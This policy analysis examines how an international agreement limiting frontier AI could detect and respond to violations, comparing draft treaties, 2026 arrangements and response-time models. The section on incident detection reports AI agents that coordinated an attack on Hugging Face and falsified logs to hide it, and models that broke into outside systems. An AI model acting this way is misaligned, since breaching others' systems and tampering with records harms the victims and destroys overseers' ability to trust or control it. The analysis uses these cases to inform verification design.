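"Credible evidence" is hard to judge in secret and in a hurry. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles. American officials said a soil sample from the site contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Outside experts and some American officials later doubted the evidence, and the factory had produced much of Sudan's medicine. An inspection beforehand might have settled the question. If A attacked B's building and it turned out to be a weather centre,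 A could not undo the attack.

MIRI also cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but cautions that precedents in general show only that states can do something, not that it works. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites as a result of those strikes, and an attack on a data centre could have a similar effect. It would destroy the chips in the building, but B might still have a copy of the model and would have even less reason to admit inspectors.

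### Leaving the agreement

A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the wording used in the American–Russian treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable every large chip cluster and all its advanced chip-making equipment, under supervision. After it leaves, the other parties may still take Protective Actions if they have credible evidence that it is working on ASI. *Article XV* on the book's website has nearly the same terms, but puts the central agency in charge of supervision.

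MIRI drafted the withdrawal article with North Korea's departure from the NPT in mind. A departing state would lose the equipment that made it dangerous, and MIRI says it found no clear precedent for terms this strict. The article also supports the agreement's basic bargain, under which only states that accept supervision may keep using AI chips.

It is less clear who would enforce the chip handover. A government that leaves in order to build a stronger AI has a strong reason to keep its chips. The draft also sets no deadlines within the 12 months, so B could appear cooperative but hand over nothing until the eleventh month. That might be too late, because in Gan's model a secret violator could catch up within six months once both sides had complied for two years. Requiring B to hand over a quarter of its chips every three months would reveal its intentions much sooner.

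The article also applies the same terms to the violator and the victim. If B cheated and A withdrew in response, A would have to give up its own chips too. A would probably stay in the agreement, ignore the limits and rely on general treaty law, which is the sort of confusion a withdrawal clause is supposed to prevent.

### Inspections that start without an accuser

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, proposed a way to start inspections without one government having to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators agreed to send from their machines. If the data showed an anomaly above an agreed level, inspectors would go to the site automatically, without a state's request or a council's approval.

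They argue that states tend not to use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. Russia protected Syria, for example. Accusers have other reasons to hold back, such as the fear of finding nothing, and an automatic trigger would help with those too. If an anomaly automatically triggered an inspection of B's building, A would not have to reveal its sources or risk its reputation, and B could admit the inspectors without seeming to give in to a rival.

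False alarms would be manageable if inspections were short. In the earlier example, weekly checks at 200 sites produced about 104 false alarms a year. If each led to an 84-hour inspection, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspections would total 364 days, or a year's work for one team, before travel. Staffing the team might be harder than paying for its flights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

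The innocent companies would bear most of the burden. Each would have foreign experts in its data centre for several days and would have to protect its secrets from them. A second, independent test of each alarm would prevent most of these visits.

Governments could also abuse the system by negotiating a weak trigger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify its level, so negotiators would have to choose one that detected secret training runs without flagging every busy cloud provider. A state that expected to cheat would press for a very high level. They also estimate that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the parties would have to revise the trigger repeatedly, and each revision would be another chance to weaken it.

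Some of the data would come from B itself, which could falsify its electricity records, and operators could decline to send readings. Chip export records from other countries are harder for B to alter, but a rival could in principle forge sales to a company in B to get inspectors into B's laboratories. Because of both risks, no single source of data should be enough to start an inspection. If an inspection were triggered automatically and B refused entry, governments would again have to decide what to do.

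### Pausing first and investigating afterwards

An inspection takes time, and a training run normally continues in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand a precautionary pause, in which the suspected state turns off some or all of its AI clusters until the investigation ends.

Pausing the run is probably the most useful step available for a short violation. If B's run stopped on day 5, inspectors could spend two months on the case and the run would still have more than nine weeks left. B could also no longer gain anything by delaying, and would want the investigation to finish quickly. An innocent developer could resume from its last saved checkpoint, losing time but very little work.

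Baker and colleagues note that a pause guarantees only that declared clusters are idle. B could switch off every declared data centre while still running chips in its secret building. In this example, A's satellites could probably tell from the building's heat whether its chips were still running, but a pause would guarantee nothing about a site that A had not found.

Baker and colleagues warn of a high economic cost. In one calculation, they price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, a two-week pause at a site with 100,000 of these chips would waste about $67 million of computing time, not counting the harm to customers who lost a service they depended on. If all 104 false alarms led to such a pause, the total would be about $7 billion a year. A pause therefore makes sense only after a second test confirms the first, or when the suspected violation is very serious.

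A narrower pause would be less disruptive. MIRI points out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could disconnect the fast cables to stop training and leave the rest running, so hospitals and businesses would keep their AI services. This may become less reliable because developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, and producing that output looks much like ordinary use.

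In a race, A could abuse this procedure by raising a doubt whenever B was close to finishing something important, gaining time on B for as long as the pause lasted. One defence is to require A to pause a comparable cluster of its own for as long as B's is off, so that A would ask for a pause only when it was seriously worried. The pause could also end automatically after perhaps 30 days unless the investigators had found something.

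Proposals differ on who should order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues would let an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Under MIRI's Article IV, the Technical Body can pause an approved training run that shows worrying capabilities for as long as it considers necessary, but either Council member can veto the order. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make both malicious and timely pauses much less likely.

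Baker and colleagues also consider responses milder than a pause. A state might commit many small violations that add up to a large one, without giving inspectors enough proof of any of them. The other parties could impose part of a penalty each time, or the whole penalty with some probability. If B lost a tenth of its next chip delivery because of suspicious gaps in its records, for example, it would have a reason to keep better records whether or not it was cheating. The penalties would also fall on honest but careless companies, so the first ones would have to be small and easy to reverse.

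### Chips that stop unless others renew them

Hardware could also enforce the agreement. In its notes on withdrawal, MIRI describes a licensing system in which manufacturers build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip works only while several parties approve it. If a country left the agreement, the others would stop renewing its licences and its chips would shut down. MIRI also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and placing data centres in third countries, which could seize them. It left these measures out of its draft, which it wanted to limit to minimal methods of deterrence.

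Licences have the same advantage as snapback, because the penalty takes effect if nobody acts. Unlike the other proposals, they would also reach chips nobody can find. If each licence lasted four weeks, B would have to renew its chips' licences at least twice during the ten weeks left in its secret run. The other parties could refuse to renew them unless B showed where the chips were and admitted inspectors. Baker and colleagues observe that the speed of detection would hardly matter if locked chips made violations impossible.

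That depends on a lock that a government cannot break, and nobody has built one. The system would also leave out the millions of chips companies already own and any that a state made for itself without a lock. At first it would mainly restrain countries that buy all their chips abroad, but it would cover more of the world's computing as the old chips wore out.

The harm from a mistake depends greatly on the design. If a licence lapsed because of a false alarm or a broken connection, the owner would lose some days of work and could restart after renewal. A permanent shut-off would destroy the cluster. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at the price of $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere. The permanent version seems to add little, except against a state that had already begun to dismantle the locks.

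The number of approvals required for renewal determines who can misuse the system. If every party must consent, any one of them can threaten to cut off a country's AI services during an unrelated trade dispute. If one approval is enough, B can renew its own licences. A middle option might be to give five states a key each and let any three renew. It would then take three refusals to switch B off, which protects B fairly well against a single hostile government but much less against an alliance.

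The American and Chinese switches would have no such protection, since each side could act alone. Each might hesitate because the other could retaliate. But their leaders would have to trust that nobody else could obtain the codes, and a military that used AI would be reluctant to run it on chips that an enemy could turn off. These problems illustrate why Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce an agreement.

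### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rival powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival pulling dangerously ahead could act without inspectors, votes or findings. It could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the rival's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the major AI powers.

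The approach is attractive while no agreement exists because it does not need one. A would need only a reasonable idea of what B was doing and a way to damage the project, without having to persuade a council or publish its intelligence. If B expected this, it might never start a project that would cost billions and that a rival could wreck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the contest stable by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

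The record of sabotage is mixed. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, had wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges by 2010, but Iran later enriched far more uranium than before. AI looks more like the Iranian case, since a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training on other chips. Sabotage might delay B by months, which could be valuable, but A would find it hard to know how long the delay was.

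False alarms are more dangerous under a pure threat of sabotage than under any of the other proposals. B can let others in to prove that the building is a weather centre if there is an agreement, but without one it may not know that A suspects it until its computers fail. B might then blame the wrong country, or treat a limited attack as the start of a war. A would also have no reliable way to learn that it had been wrong.

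The threat is easy to abuse because nobody has to define what it forbids. Any country that is falling behind can claim that its rival's progress is threatening, and even an ordinary commercial training run might count as a threat. Deterrence also requires some assurance that a state will be safe if it holds back. If state A threatens state B, B has that assurance only if A can check what B is doing and chooses to believe what it finds. Without it, B has good reasons to bury its data centres and spread its chips over many small sites, which would make any later agreement much harder to verify.

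## AI arrangements in force in 2026 and how quickly incidents came to light

No government has adopted any of these drafts. The arrangements that existed by late November 2026 were more modest. The United States and China had promised to warn each other about AI accidents. Six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and two of them had offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The European Union had a regulator with legal powers over AI developers, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, had opened an AI convention for signature.

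They compare as follows at the six stages between a first concern and withdrawal:

| Arrangement | Concern and clarification | Fact-finding | Finding | Response | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Either government can alert the other; no public deadline for an answer | No public provision | No public provision | No public provision | No public terms |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee can question the company | The auditor | None with legal force | No legal penalty | At will |
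| Evaluator pledges | Evaluators can raise what they see | The evaluators | None with legal force | No legal penalty | At will |
| EU AI Act | The Commission requests information by a date it sets | The Commission evaluates the model | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Corrective measures, market restrictions, fines | A developer can leave the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention | States consult one another | No inspectors | No body with power to decide | No sanctions | About three months' notice |

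### The American–Chinese channel

The channel between China and the United States for AI incidents came out of trade talks. Officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of an economic consultation in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that his government had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel at their Washington summit a few days later, and both governments announced it on 26 September.

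The two announcements describe the channel's scope differently. The American text, as quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to AI incidents. The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred term, but if a fairly ordinary system caused the damage, one side could claim that the channel did not apply.

Neither government has published rules for operating the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no date for it to open and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. There is also no public list of contacts or public deadline for sending or answering an alert. Officials may have settled some of this privately.

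Outside experts disagree about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If this year's two best-known OpenAI incidents had involved China, Triolo's trigger would have covered both, but Chan's might not have covered either.

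Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would like designated contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Contacts are important. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

A government also can't pass on information about incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. China and the United States each have parts of such a system. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report certain safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But neither rule was written with a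 foreign government in mind, and someone would still have to decide which reports to share.

The November meetings added little. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

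Bessent later added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (2026). In the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreeing on such a duty would at least give each side something specific to ask the other about.

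### Why an accident report is different from an accusation

After an accident, both governments usually gain from a quick and honest call. If AI agents from an American company got into a Chinese power grid, both the United States and China would want China to know that this was not an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that it was unclear how either government would give the other that assurance.

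If State A suspects State B of a forbidden training run, however, B gains from silence. A therefore needs B to have a duty to answer by a deadline, a way to check the answer, and someone to decide whether it is true. Neither government has announced any of these for the new channel. The two countries also made no promise to restrict their training runs or data centres, so A could prove that the run took place without showing a breach.

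War on the Rocks makes a similar point and describes the channel as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding) rather than arms control. The channel's precedents are the American–Soviet hotline of 1963 and the risk-reduction centres the two countries agreed on in 1987. The centres began handling cyber incidents in 2013.

Governments have sometimes sent accusations through such channels anyway. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, but Obama had no right to an investigation or a ruling.

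The United States has also made accusations about AI without using a channel. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Straits Times reported that China called the charge groundless. The accusation and the denial then had equal standing, as in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

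Using one channel for both purposes would probably discourage B from reporting accidents. American aviation has a partial solution. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, though the regulator may still record the violation. An AI agreement could offer similar leniency to a state that reported an accident promptly. The leniency would have to exclude anything inspectors had already asked about, because otherwise a state could wait until it was about to be caught and then report its violation as an accident.

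### Company promises in the United States

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

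An outside auditor might notice a problem that managers had missed or ignored. But if the auditor reported that a company had broken its own rules, the company could correct the fault, dispute the report or leave the accord. A legal penalty looks unlikely for now, since Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The accord also creates no duty to foreign governments, so one country could not invoke it against a company in another.

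On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month.

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn of a violation much sooner than an auditor who visits once a year, because they could watch a training run in progress. Their value depends on what they may see, whom they may tell and who can dismiss them. If they can contact an affected government directly, the company does not control when that government is warned, but a strict confidentiality agreement may leave them unable to act on what they know.

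These pledges would be more useful to an international agreement if developers in several countries made them on the same terms. If only A's companies admit evaluators, B learns something about A without revealing anything about itself.

### The EU's powers over developers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has by far the most complete procedure. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, once developers place them on the EU market. The Act allows a developer to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as A and B's cap, but the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

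If the Commission has doubts about a developer, it can proceed as follows:

1. It requests documents and information, explains why it wants them and sets a deadline. It may hold an informal dialogue with the developer first.
2. If the information is inadequate, or the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. A scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert.
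3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer first sees the preliminary findings and can reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

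The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and made its first requests that month. A request for information is the lowest formal step and does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

This procedure avoids two of the problems with the international drafts. The Commission does not need the consent of the accused developer or its government, and it can fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access, regardless of how the model behaves.

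But the deadlines apply only to the developer. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to evaluate a model, reach a decision or impose a fine, and the Commission has been slow to enforce a similar law, the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. An investigation that long would be useful only against a company that kept breaking the rules for years.

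The Commission's leverage also comes from the size of the European market, so it would have little leverage over B's secret project if B never sold the model in Europe. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Within those limits, an EU government that had joined an AI agreement could benefit from the Commission's power to question companies.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory should send its first report within two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Further reports should follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The time limit for the first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model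 was involved, which can be long after the event.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so in principle it could bind states in a way the other arrangements do not. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but signing alone does not bind them to its rules. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. China did not take part in the negotiations.

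The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on training runs or computing power, does not cover national defence, and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention must try to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all the member states, can help them reach a friendly settlement. There is no deadline, no compulsory court and no penalty if the talks fail. Such clauses are common in treaties about human rights standards, where the parties mostly compare laws and reports, but this one would help A very little with B's building.

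### How long developers took to establish what had happened

Any escalation procedure depends on someone finding out what an AI system did. In 2026, several AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests or training. The developers owned the AI systems and held many of the records, so they had far better access to the evidence than A's inspectors would have in B.

The cases are an imperfect guide, because none of them involved a state hiding a breach of an agreement, and the developers eventually published what they had found. A government with something to conceal could take much longer to answer, or never answer. The record also omits undiscovered incidents, which probably makes detection look faster than it is. But the developers were under no treaty deadline, and a binding one might have hurried them.

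The table counts days from the start of each incident.

| Incident | Someone noticed | Developer traced it to its own system | Affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | By 16 July (day 5) | 20 July (day 9) | By 16 July, from its own discovery |
| Australian Medicare access, 18 June | No date found | No date found | 10 September (day 84) |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | No date found | By 30 July (day 91 or later for the earliest) | No date found |

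Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. That was 46 days after the attack began and 37 days after OpenAI identified the source.

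METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Investigators can normally treat a developer's logs as a record of what its systems did, even if they distrust the developer, but here the systems had altered some of the logs themselves. Copies or hashes of the logs stored outside the agents' reach would have been harder to tamper with.

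For an early response to a suspicion, the nine days matter more than the 46. OpenAI could stop the agents as soon as it knew they were responsible, without first understanding their behaviour. A council deciding on sanctions would want to know more. An agreement could therefore set a short deadline for a first attribution, which would be enough for a pause or an order to preserve records, and a later deadline for the full account.

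The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health data portal. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

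The two dates do not show whether OpenAI was unaware of the access for most of the 84 days, or knew and took weeks to check the facts and decide whom to tell. Better monitoring would address the first problem, while the second would require a duty to notify by a deadline.

A rule like the EU code's five-day limit would help only in the second case. If a developer first learned of an intrusion on day 80, it could report on day 84 and still be on time. Because the deadline runs from awareness, it can even give a developer a reason not to look hard. Drafters could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to search their records at fixed intervals, perhaps every two weeks, for access to outside systems. A developer that skipped a search would then be in breach even if it knew of no intrusion.

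Anthropic and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, 13 to 17 weeks before the announcement, though Anthropic may have told the organisations sooner. It disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September.

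The Hugging Face attack was probably quicker to trace because the victim noticed it and made it public. OpenAI then knew roughly when and where to look in its own records, and found the source in four days. If the victim notices nothing, the developer must find one unauthorised connection among a great many ordinary ones without that help. A secret training run has no outside victim to raise the alarm, so in this respect it is more like the Australian case than the Hugging Face attack.

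These dates also matter for the American–Chinese channel. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, China would have known about the attack by 16 July at the latest. The United States could not have explained it before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. For at least four days, American officials could honestly have said only that they did not know who was behind it. It would help if the channel required a first message within a day, with at least the time of the incident, the systems affected and a fixed date for the next message. China would then have less reason to treat a few days without an explanation as a sign of guilt.

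## How long a response can take before it comes too late

OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the IAEA's Board took 37 months to find Iran in non-compliance. Whether either would be quick enough under an AI agreement depends on how far a violator could get in that time. Gan tries to calculate this in the model that defined the response window.

### The condition a response has to meet

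The model has two countries, a leader and a follower. Both stop improving their most advanced AI on the same day and continue only their safety research. Some months later the follower resumes in secret. The leader stays paused until it has detected this and restarted its own programme, or until the agreed pause ends, whichever comes first. It restarts while still ahead only if

min(D + ℓ, R) < T(d)

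where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities, and

- d is the month of the pause in which the follower starts to cheat,
- D is the detection delay,
- ℓ is the implementation delay, from the alarm to the leader's restart,
- R is the number of months of the pause still to run, and
- T(d) is the catch-up time of a follower that starts to cheat in month d.

Gan puts the follower six months behind the leader but its catch-up time at 12 months. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower's progress slows towards the end. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G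 is the initial gap and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

The follower's own research speeds up during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. A follower that cheats after one year therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day, and after two years four times as fast. Diffusion stays at the same speed because the gap between the two countries is the same. With both included, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, although a comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change.

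The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. The pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. From then, full-speed development would take 18 months to produce AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls these numbers inputs to a scenario and does not claim to have estimated them.

Suppose the agreed pause lasts 24 months and the leader needs nine months to respond, perhaps six to notice the violation and three to investigate and restart. If the follower cheats on the first day, the leader restarts three months before the follower would have caught up. If the follower waits a year, it catches up after 8.61 months, and the leader restarts about twelve days too late. If it waits until month 18, it can't catch up before the pause ends, because it would need 7.10 months and only six remain. A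 nine-month response is too slow for violations that begin between about month 10½ and month 16½, based on interpolation between Gan's figures.

The protection late in the pause depends on the pause ending on schedule. If both governments expect to renew it, R is much longer than the time left before the scheduled end, and a nine-month response is still too slow.

Gan's condition also treats being overtaken as losing, which may be too pessimistic. In the scenario, even a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day reaches the top level first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has little research capacity and nobody left to learn from once it is ahead. A late response is therefore disastrous only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's computers.

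### Why a slow procedure also weakens deterrence

Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan chose these figures for illustration. They combine the risk of catastrophe, the value of strategic control and the cost of development.

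Compared with complying, a violator gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, because a race follows. A 32 per cent chance of being caught within the response window is therefore enough to deter it. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. With a 12-month window, reducing its chance of success to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the maximum either country would pay for.

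As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of catching a violation in time, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating once the window falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9.

This date assumes no implementation delay and findings that are always true, so in effect the agreement has no procedure between alarm and response. A delay of one month brings the date forward to month 14.8, and a delay of two months brings it to month 10.9. If the accused had 10 days to answer, investigators had 60 and a council had 30, the delay would be about 3.3 months, not counting the time needed to restart work. On Gan's figures, cooperation would then break down at about month 6.

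### How long the earlier cases took

A 1989 American government paper on verifying a strategic arms treaty, which Gan cites, separated collecting information from judging whether cheating mattered and preparing timely countermeasures. In the older cases, delays at these stages had different causes. In the table, a finding is a formal decision where some body could make one. For the American–Russian treaties, it is the American government's own public verdict; for the chemical attacks, the investigators' first report; and for snapback, the notification that started the 30 days.

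| Case | Start of the count | Time to a finding | From finding to response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Security Council orders a declaration, April 1991 | 3½ months | 28 days | Council condemns Iraq and widens inspections |
| North Korea | Discrepancies in samples, summer 1992 | About 9 months | 40 days | Council asks for access, without sanctions |
| Iran, first case | Public disclosure, August 2002 | 37 months | 15 months | First UN sanctions |
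| Syria, reactor | American briefing, April 2008 | 38 months | None came | None |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite sighting, July 1983 | 19 months | 15 months | United States drops the SALT limits |
| INF missile | American complaints, from 2013 | 7–18 months | About 54 months | United States suspends the treaty |
| New START | Refused inspection, August 2022 | 5–6 months | 2–3 months | United States withholds data |
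| Syria, chemical attacks | Ltamenah attacks, March 2017 | 37 months | 12 months | Syria loses its vote in the OPCW |
| Iran, snapback | European complaint, January 2020 | 67 months | 30 days | UN sanctions return |
| CFC-11 | Published measurements, May 2018 | No finding | No formal response | China closes illegal plants |

Only Iraq, North Korea and New START went from first suspicion to a response within Gan's initial window of 12 months. This excludes CFC-11, which never reached a finding. Iraq and New START would also have met the window after it shrinks to 8.61 months at one year, but only Iraq would have met the 5.74 months left after two. The comparison makes the old procedures look better than they were because it counts from first suspicion, and Iraq had by then been cheating for most of a decade.

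In another respect it is unfair to them. In Gan's model, the leader responds by resuming its own work, which needs no Security Council vote. The closest equivalents are the American decisions on the INF Treaty and New START, which took about 54 months and less than three months, respectively.

Governments spent most of the time deciding what to do with evidence they already had. Diplomacy took 22 of the 37 months in Iran's first case and nearly all of the 67 months before snapback. Getting access took the next most time, including three years in the case of Syria's reactor. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that states have managed before. Even then, the political stages would still be slow.

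A deadline can shorten the wait for access if the agreement treats a refusal as a violation, and it can force a council to vote. Drafters can also save time by naming in the agreement the body that will assign blame, since having to create one delayed the Syrian chemical weapons case. But a deadline can't reveal an unknown site, and a deadline for the accused doesn't hurry an accuser that prefers to wait. 45 states took more than thirteen months to send Russia the question about Navalny, while Russia took only ten days to reply.

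Accusers act when they are about to lose a right, as the Europeans did when they triggered snapback seven weeks before it expired. An AI agreement could end a state's right to complain some months after the state first had the evidence, though this would encourage governments to accuse early, on weak grounds.

### A timetable for an AI violation

MIRI's draft sets deadlines for only about six days of the process, five for an answer and one for access. Combining the longer timetable above with the schedule of routine checks shows how much of Gan's window remains for the restart, assuming the first check after the violation begins detects it.

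| | Checks every 13 weeks | Weekly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a check | 91 days | 7 days |
| Answer, investigation and vote | 100 days | 100 days |
| Total | 6.3 months | 3.5 months |
| Left for a restart, violation at the start | 5.7 months | 8.5 months |
| Left after one year | 2.3 months | 5.1 months |
| Left after two years | Too late | 2.2 months |

Quarterly checks would thus be adequate in the first year and useless by the end of the second. Weekly checks leave some time to respond throughout, but only at sites that inspectors know about.

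Hidden sites could take far longer to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100-class chips under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Mines would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building easier still, since equipment and staff can arrive without attracting attention. Both may be easier to detect than an underwater site once they are finished, but their construction is much easier to hide. The six-month detection delay in the nine-month example could be too short for such sites.

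### Changing the assumptions

Gan's follower is weak. Its own research is equivalent to what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce, and it depends heavily on learning from the leader. A stronger rival leaves much less time:

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| Six months behind, keeps pace by its own research alone | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
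| Six months behind, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

In the last case, even the timetable with weekly checks fails within the first year. If two countries have equal AI, the follower has no gap to close and is ahead as soon as it cheats. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, the window is 12 months at first and 3.86 months after two years.

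MIRI's estimate is closer to the second row. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A nine-month response would then come too late even if it started on the first day.

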